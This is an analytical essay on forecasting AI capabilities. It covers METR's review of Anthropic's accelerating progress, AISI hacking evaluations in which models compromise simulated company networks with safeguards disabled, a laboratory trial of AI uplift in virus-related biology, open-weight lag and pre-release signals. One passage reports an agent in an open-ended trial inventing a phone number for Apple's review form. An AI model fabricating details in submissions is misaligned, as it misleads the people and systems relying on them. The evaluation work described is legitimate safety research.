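METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

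#### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Full publication might not have settled the matter, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

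Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also has an interest in how the public sees its progress, because it was preparing to go public that month. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

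Anthropic's earlier public account had been more cautious. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both "less than 2" and "about 2" could describe that evidence, but they give readers quite different impressions.

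METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the August document. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". When a developer says it is below a threshold, outsiders should therefore ask for the estimate and its range.

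### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had already put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, from August and September; and Model 4, from September and October.

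The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is smaller than the margin of error. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they continue to improve too fast for Claude Mythos Preview to have been a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. As thezvi points out, one could argue for that interpretation if only the public models were counted.

The three extra models may add less evidence than three models normally would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. dprkay suspects they are different versions of the models already on the chart. If so, they add little to what a forecaster could learn from the public models, and much of the new information comes from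 Model 4.

Unreleased models can bias an outsider's estimate of the trend in either direction. If a developer always waits two months before releasing a model, the public trend is two months late but has the right slope. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, and a true pace of 20 points a year looks like 15. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is.

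Adding unreleased models can create the opposite error. If an analyst plots old models at their release dates and new ones at the dates they finished training, the trend line becomes steeper. Moving the end of a 12-month trend two months earlier raises its apparent pace by 20%, even if the actual pace has not changed. An analyst should use the same kind of date for every model and fit the released models separately as a check.

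### Why the pace might have changed

#### Catching up

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, responded to METR's assessment in November 2026 with a simpler explanation. The industry-wide trend became about twice as steep in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, whose reasoning models took the lead. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled and it took the lead. Each company therefore had one speed-up of about the same size, and Anthropic's may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

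This explanation fits both the fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers and METR's warning that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. METR's finding about compute is some evidence against it, since more reinforcement learning needs more compute. But Anthropic could have moved compute from initial training to reinforcement learning while its total kept growing at the old rate.

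#### A jump in model size

A single jump from a larger model can look like a faster pace of progress. Mythos, for example, is a larger class of model than Opus. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, and a larger model adds a one-time 6 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced results from that year has a slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the true pace.

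Figures from Anthropic give this explanation some support. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it, within the margin of error. If Mythos had sped up all of Anthropic's research at once, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to gain more, though any effect on research would take time to show in a finished model.

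dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's chart well. On this reading, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain that next year's forecast shouldn't repeat, but a real change of pace remains.

#### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

METR warns that AECI leans towards tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate the overall improvement. But WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is also a coding test, which suggests that gains may depend on the conditions in which a model works as well as on the subject.

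METR also saw evidence to the contrary, since AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Forecasters can largely ignore this dispute for questions about a coding benchmark. A speed-up in AECI deserves much less weight when the question is about legal advice or running a business.

#### AI doing more of the research

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

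METR (2026) had made similar complaints in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised the small sample and coarse answer options in a staff survey, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR's own survey that month (METR, 2026) shows how much the wording of a question matters. Respondents said AI had made them a median of three times as fast, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

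Records of merged code avoid the problems of self-reports but have others. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Doubling each researcher's output also doesn't double the pace of progress if researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

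The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. METR believes that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, the pace should have kept rising during 2026, unless the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break, though the data are sparse. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, but readers can't judge how strong those signs are.

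AI assistance probably explains some of the acceleration, since METR examined far more evidence than it could publish and some of its staff had not expected to find so much. The public evidence doesn't support attributing a share as precise as 80% to AI assistance, and catching up could plausibly explain much of the initial break.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the next year:

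| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Anthropic's pace levels off, and other leading developers show no second break | Several developers speed up again at about the same time |
| A jump in model size | Later models of the same size improve at the old pace | Models of the same size keep improving at the faster pace |
| Easily checked tasks | Tests that need expert judgement show little change | Those tests show a break of similar size |
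| AI-assisted research | The pace rises again after each better assistant arrives | The pace stays flat while the assistants improve a lot |

These explanations can all be partly true, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. For example, several developers might have sped up together because they adopted the same new training method. An experiment would be more convincing. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to use last year's AI models and compare their progress with that of projects using the newest ones. This would be expensive and would miss benefits that spread between teams, but it would measure the effect of AI assistance much more directly than a poll does.

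METR's time horizons would normally provide an independent check. By the earlier rule of thumb that 5 index points equal one doubling of the time horizon, a pace of 15 points a year doubles it every four months, and 29 points a year doubles it every two months. That difference would normally be obvious within half a year, but METR doesn't have tasks long enough to measure it.

Revenue is another check on the pace of progress, since it doesn't depend directly on benchmark scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose. Anthropic had been growing at a steady 10 times a year, and OpenAI at a steady 3 to 4. An industry-wide capability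 trend can speed up for the same reason when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

### How far to move a forecast

The 1.9 figure applies to one company, so an outsider shouldn't multiply the old industry trend by it. The figure for all developers is 1.4, which implies that the old trend of 15 points a year has risen to 21. The record on Epoch AI's index rose at a similar pace, 19 points a year, between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. But Anthropic now holds that record, and if it keeps improving at its recent pace of 29 points a year on METR's chart, the whole frontier could advance nearly that fast.

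These possibilities can go into a forecast as separate cases. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 190 and a slope of 0.15, on which the formula behind the index gives today's best model, at 174 points, a score of 8%. The probabilities below are one reasonable judgement:

| Pace over the next year | Probability | Index in a year | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (old trend) | 25% | 189 | 46% |
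| 21 points (all developers) | 45% | 195 | 68% |
| 29 points (Anthropic's recent pace) | 30% | 203 | 88% |

The average is 68%, compared with 46% for someone who ignores the possible acceleration. The spread matters as much as this increase, because the cases differ by 42 percentage points even before the forecaster allows for errors in the index or the benchmark. The range should extend further at both ends, since growing AI assistance could push the pace above 29 points and a bottleneck could slow it. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months but isn't confident that none exists.

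If the question is about what exists inside a laboratory, the forecaster should also add an allowance for unreleased models. At 29 points a year, a model two months ahead would score about 5 points higher.

The forecaster should also write down in advance what would change these probabilities. The three cases predict index values of about 182, 185 and 189 six months from now. With an error of 3 points either way, a record of 189 would make the old trend very unlikely, while a record of 185 would barely help distinguish between the three cases.

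## Using independent tests of dangerous capabilities

A forecaster who expects the best model to score 189 on Epoch AI's index in six months can't tell from that score whether the model will be able to break into a company's network. Some of the best public evidence on harm comes from outside testers, both government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private bodies such as Irregular and SecureBio.

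These testers write many of their own tasks and keep them private, which makes contamination less likely. They sometimes get a model before its release, and developers often switch off some of its safeguards for them. The public version of Astra rarely completes a request for a demonstration attack, so testing only that version would mostly measure the safeguards. The testers also choose tasks that are linked to a particular harm. A benchmark might test whether a model can exploit one flaw, while AISI also tests whether it can start from a single machine and take control of a whole network.

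### How much access testers get

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside testers. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer shares | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests | Whether there are obvious dangers; finding none gives only basic assurance |
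| AL2 | Retrain the model on the tester's own data and see how likely it was to produce each token | How the developer ran its own tests | A more reliable upper limit on the model's ability, and how well its safeguards hold up under attack |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate estimate, including abilities that prompts alone don't reveal |

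Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 tries. A tester with AL1 access who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the tester can calculate that answer's probability from the token probabilities.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include this minimum in AL1. But outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing, which requires AL3 access, on a closed model. If a tester had little time or access, failing to find a dangerous capability should therefore change a forecast much less than finding one.

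### AISI's hacking trend

AISI has published the clearest public trend in a dangerous capability. By July 2026, its "narrow" suite had 96 tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small self-contained system. Experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated how long the rest would take them. It uses these times to calculate time horizons, as METR does for software. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which suits questions about attackers who need a model to be fairly reliable.

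AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models from different years, but it understates what an attacker using more tokens could achieve. Recent models also benefit more from extra tokens, so the limit holds them back the most, and the trend probably makes progress look slower than it is.

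In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one, so forecasts based on the older estimate would soon have been far too low. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

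Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends in April. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 had been released only seven months earlier. It wasn't the best hacking model of its time, so comparing the new models with it exaggerates the jump, but AISI also found that both were well above the 4.7-month trend.

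AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it had no tasks hard enough to show where the models begin to fail, and it had timed few people on the six longest tasks. The earlier trend is better supported. The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model is left out, and METR's software tasks give 4.2 months at the same 80% success rate. A forecaster in May could reasonably have used 4.7 months as the slow case and given substantial weight to a faster trend.

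### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. The range for the 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

An early version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two Mythos versions could be chance. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model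 had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement. Forecasters who date a capability by a model's first announcement can miss improvements between versions.

These networks were much easier to attack than a well-run company's because they had planted weaknesses, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said its evidence could not show how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems, or when AI would reach any particular capability threshold.

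#### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That forecast was wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed, with their hacking safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

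GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The network was weaker than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the model disguise its connections as internal traffic, so it could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. These weaknesses may partly explain why AISI's forecast was wrong, but Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed.

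The result reduces May's uncertainty about defended systems. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, cautioned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. A forecaster could now reasonably expect the best models to compromise some well-configured small networks that nobody is watching, but the evidence is much weaker for networks with an alert team.

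Irregular's tests on real systems also show a large gain. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which is a good reason not to assume that models will solve challenges in the order the difficulty labels suggest.

### Why biology is harder to forecast

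A hacking test happens on a computer, as a real attack does, but a written biology test leaves out much of the difficulty of dangerous biological work, which requires someone to handle cells and equipment in a laboratory.

In written tests, models now beat AISI's expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, so the paper's headline claim that novices were 4.16 times more accurate appears to be based on an odds ratio. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a similar result from AISI, in which non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as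 those with only the internet.

#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this help carries over to the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

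The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 with AI did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference well within chance. The result was also far from what anyone had expected:

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
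| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences in the full sample was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps in the procedures. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

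Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. It therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit from these models for these users. The fivefold gain in writing plans would have been a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A benchmark written by experts would miss most of these problems.

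The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. Newer models may make fewer errors, and people may have become better at using them, so 1.4 is a starting point for forecasts about today's models and could easily be too low. A forecaster should write separate questions about plans and laboratory results, and expect plans to change sooner.

### Open-ended trials as early warning

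An eight-week trial with 153 people is too slow to keep up with new models. The open-ended trials that Kapoor and colleagues recommend are a quicker, rougher alternative. They are meant to show the most an agent can achieve in favourable conditions. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, because an ability that needs such help today may soon be widespread without that help.

The records of a run can be more informative than whether it succeeded. In the App Store trial, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form, so Apple can't assume that the details in an automated submission are real. Nearly all of the cost came from checking whether Apple had finished its review. A spammer could use a simple program for that part, so cost would not prevent mass submissions for long.

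These trials are a poor basis for a trend. The agent can look things up on the internet, where the available information keeps growing, so a repeat a year later isn't the same test. Often the only people who write up a trial are those who ran it. A forecaster should use the first success as a starting date and then estimate how long the ability will take to become cheap and reliable.

### When open-weight models catch up

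The open-weight lag turns a closed model's success into a rough date for when anyone can download a model that is as good.

Testers measure the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI is more confident in the first comparison because there were many more tasks than networks. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026.

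Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their jump in April 2026. Adding the lag to that month gives a forecast of when an open model would match them:

| Source of the lag | Lag | Forecast match |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, 2026 | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| AISI's hacking tests, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

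Andrew Strait, an AISI official, made a similar forecast before anyone could check it. On 4 June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported his view that open models might be only five to seven months behind, which implies a match between September and November.

This method assumes that open models will catch up with a sudden jump as quickly as they catch up with ordinary progress. AISI warned that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether they will. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points and four months implies that open models gain about 2 points a month. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 6 points above the previous trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. Adding those 6 points to the average gap gives 14 points, which would take seven months to close at that rate and would move the forecast from August to November. Open models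 could also improve suddenly, especially if other developers work out what produced the jump in closed models.

#### Did an open model match them?

The first test of the forecast came slightly before the forecast period began. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that it later published them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. If "match" means completing the network at least once, an open model had done so by about the end of July.

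If the forecast meant equal performance, Kimi K3 fell short. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though the gap between Kimi K3's one success in ten and GPT-5.5's three in ten could easily be. Some of those American models may be newer than April's, which would make the comparison stricter than the forecast requires.

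Later evidence is mixed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. At that lag, an open model would match April's results in October or November. In November, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported tests by the company Vals on two simulated networks. An open DeepSeek model averaged 73%, and OpenAI's restricted hacking model averaged 81%. The scores are close, but Vals used different networks, and the report doesn't compare DeepSeek with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The stricter forecast may have come true by the end of November, but these results don't establish it.

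The looser definition may still matter to a defender. An attacker who succeeds once in ten tries has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000 with the first model and $26 with the second. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

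The same method gives a forecast for Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model would solve the range between January and April 2027. If Kimi K3's results are typical, the first success could come early in that period, with reliable success some months later. A forecasting question about the range should therefore specify how many of ten attempts must succeed and whether AISI has to fix the router first.

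## Reading signals that come before a release

The open-weight lag gives a range of several months, which is too wide to predict whether a particular model will come out in the next few weeks. Forecasters need evidence about the model itself, which can range from a developer's formal warning to a stray mention of its name in a web page's code.

### How much one signal should change a forecast

The strength of a signal depends on how much more often it appears when a release is near than when it isn't. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and forecasters multiply the odds by it:

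odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 20% chance that a developer will release its next model within 30 days. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then a new model name appears in the developer's software. If such names are three times as likely to appear in the 30 days before a release as in other 30-day periods, the odds rise to 0.75. The probability is now 0.75/1.75, or 43%, so the release is still less likely than not.

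The ratio should come from a count of past cases. If new names turned up before 12 of 20 releases (60%) and in 8 of 40 periods that didn't lead to one (20%), the ratio is 3. The 60% is useless without the second count, which people tend to skip because hardly anyone writes about a rumour that came to nothing.

The absence of a name is also evidence. In the same counts, a name is absent before 40% of releases and in 80% of the other periods. The likelihood ratio for absence is therefore 0.5, which lowers a 20% chance of a release to 11%.

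### What each kind of signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | Typical notice | Who might mislead, and why | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's warning | Existence, a dangerous ability | Weeks to months | The developer, to look advanced or responsible | See whether the developer takes costly precautions |
| System card of a sibling model | Likely abilities of the same generation | Weeks to months | The developer, by leaving things out | Compare earlier pairs of siblings |
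| Limited preview | Existence, ability | Days to months | Early customers, to keep their access | Find out who has access and on what terms |
| Anonymous model on a public site | Ability, a nearby release | Days to weeks | The developer, to hide its identity | Compare its answers with those of known models |
| Leaked document or code | Name, plans, sometimes size | Days to months | Forgers, to get attention | Find the original and ask the developer |
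| Data-centre construction, chip orders | Upper limit on training size | Months to years | Builders and suppliers, to attract investors | Look at satellite photographs and power permits |
| Research paper or result | Methods, selected abilities | Weeks to years | Researchers, by showing their best results | Repeat the work on an open-weight model |

Data centres give the longest notice of a new model but the least detail about it. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas. Satellite photographs can show such a site under construction, but not which model will use it, when training will start or how many of the chips will serve existing customers rather than train the model. Chip orders don't show these things either, and the chips may take months to arrive.

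Research results are closer to the product. OpenAI published Astra's mathematical results and a post on ARC-AGI-3 settings about a month before the launch. The absence of a paper means little, because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

System cards are useful because developers often build several models from similar methods, but those models can still differ in the most important ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. But only Astra reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI had released Sol first, a forecaster could have used its results to predict Astra's coding score quite well without predicting that Astra would reach the threshold.

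The wording of a card can also hint at unreleased models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a passage that calls Astra OpenAI's "first externally released model" to reach that threshold. This leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. The evidence is weak, since a careful lawyer might choose the same words if no such model existed.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI warned on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, but it gave no scores or release date. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to slow its own work. Still, OpenAI had some interest in publicity, since it gave the story first to Axios, which published it as *OpenAI slows release of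 Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's language became firmer before it designated Astra Critical on 1 September. On 18 August, it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. The statements of 7 and 18 August probably relied partly on the same tests, so a forecaster who had already changed their forecast a lot on 7 August should have changed it only a little more on the 18th.

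OpenAI had given a similar but vaguer warning before. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of hacking ability. That warning cites a test result from August 2025, and OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so the warning came at most six months before the release.

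After each warning, OpenAI made the designation it had said was possible. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and OpenAI decides both when to warn and when to designate. Its warnings are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI will announce than of what independent testers will find.

The August warning is harder to interpret as a signal of the release date. Developers usually run their most demanding safety tests on a model that is nearly finished, so such tests suggest that a release is close. But if the tests find something dangerous, the developer needs time to build safeguards. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for this reason. On 7 August, a forecaster could reasonably have raised the chance of a release by the end of the year and lowered the chance of one within two weeks.

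### The Claude Mythos leak

Leaks can contain details that a developer would not yet choose to publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Fortune, 26 March) that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. In one of them, a draft blog post, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Claude Mythos, a model in a new tier larger and more expensive than Opus. It claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and planned to give early access to organisations that defend against hackers.

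Fortune had good grounds for believing the draft was real. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the files separately. The draft had the headings and publication date of a real web page. The store also held plans for a private retreat for chief executives and a file about an employee's parental leave, which a publicity stunt would be unlikely to include. Anthropic then settled the matter by blaming the leak on human error and confirming that customers were testing a new model.

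The draft also called the model Capybara. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of the post later surfaced that differed only in the model's name. Both names referred to the same model, so a forecast of two new models would have been wrong.

The leak was less useful for forecasting scores or dates. "Dramatically higher" is not a number that can be plotted on a trend, and a draft announcement can change before publication. Anthropic's staff had had access to an early version since 24 February, so the public was 30 days behind them. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, but the general public had to wait until June for Fable 5. With Astra, ChatGPT subscribers began to get access a day after the first selected organisations. A limited preview shows that a model works, but general access can follow anywhere from a day to a few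 months later.

### The mistaken identity of Hunter Alpha

Developers sometimes test a model by putting it on a public site under a false name. On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A week later, Reuters reported in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) that people suspected the model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V4 model was widely expected. That same day, Xiaomi's AI team announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro (RTHK, 2026).

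People were right that a release was near, since Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro at about the same time as the announcement. They were wrong about the developer because they relied on clues that fitted several companies. When Reuters tested Hunter Alpha, the model described itself as Chinese and trained mainly in Chinese, according to DZRH News.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that the model is DeepSeek's, 30% that it comes from another Chinese developer and 30% that it comes from elsewhere. If 95% of Chinese models would describe themselves this way, and 5% of others, the clue changes the probabilities as follows:

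| Developer | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 40% | 56% |
| Another Chinese company | 30% | 42% |
| A company elsewhere | 30% | 2% |

DeepSeek's share rises only because the clue almost rules out foreign companies. Its odds against other Chinese developers stay at 4 to 3.

Self-descriptions are also unreliable because a model can pick them up from other models' output in its training data. Comparing Hunter Alpha's answers with those of DeepSeek's existing models would have been a better test, though similar answers would not have been conclusive, since the head of Xiaomi's team, Luo Fuli, used to work at DeepSeek and may have brought some of its methods along. At least one analyst, Umur Ozkul, concluded that the model was "likely not DeepSeek V4", as quoted in Ground News' *Mystery AI ‘Hunter Alpha’ Sparks Speculation of Secret DeepSeek Launch*.

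### One leak, many reports

At the end of October, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the name "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics. The menu still offered only GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seemed to be sending some requests to a new model without telling anyone. In one account, the new model had handled 19.8% of the usage.

The story spread quickly. 金融界 covered it on 2 November in *OpenAI的GPT-6.2 Astra被曝在Codex测试，Anthropic的Claude新模型曝光* (2026), and IT之家 followed a day later with *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出* (2026). EconoTimes published *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) on 6 November, and Kiến Thức also covered the story in *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*.

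These four reports all go back to the same statistics page, so they count as one leak. A forecaster who began at 20% and gave the leak a likelihood ratio of 3 would arrive at 43%. Applying that ratio separately to each report would multiply the odds by 81 and give 95%.

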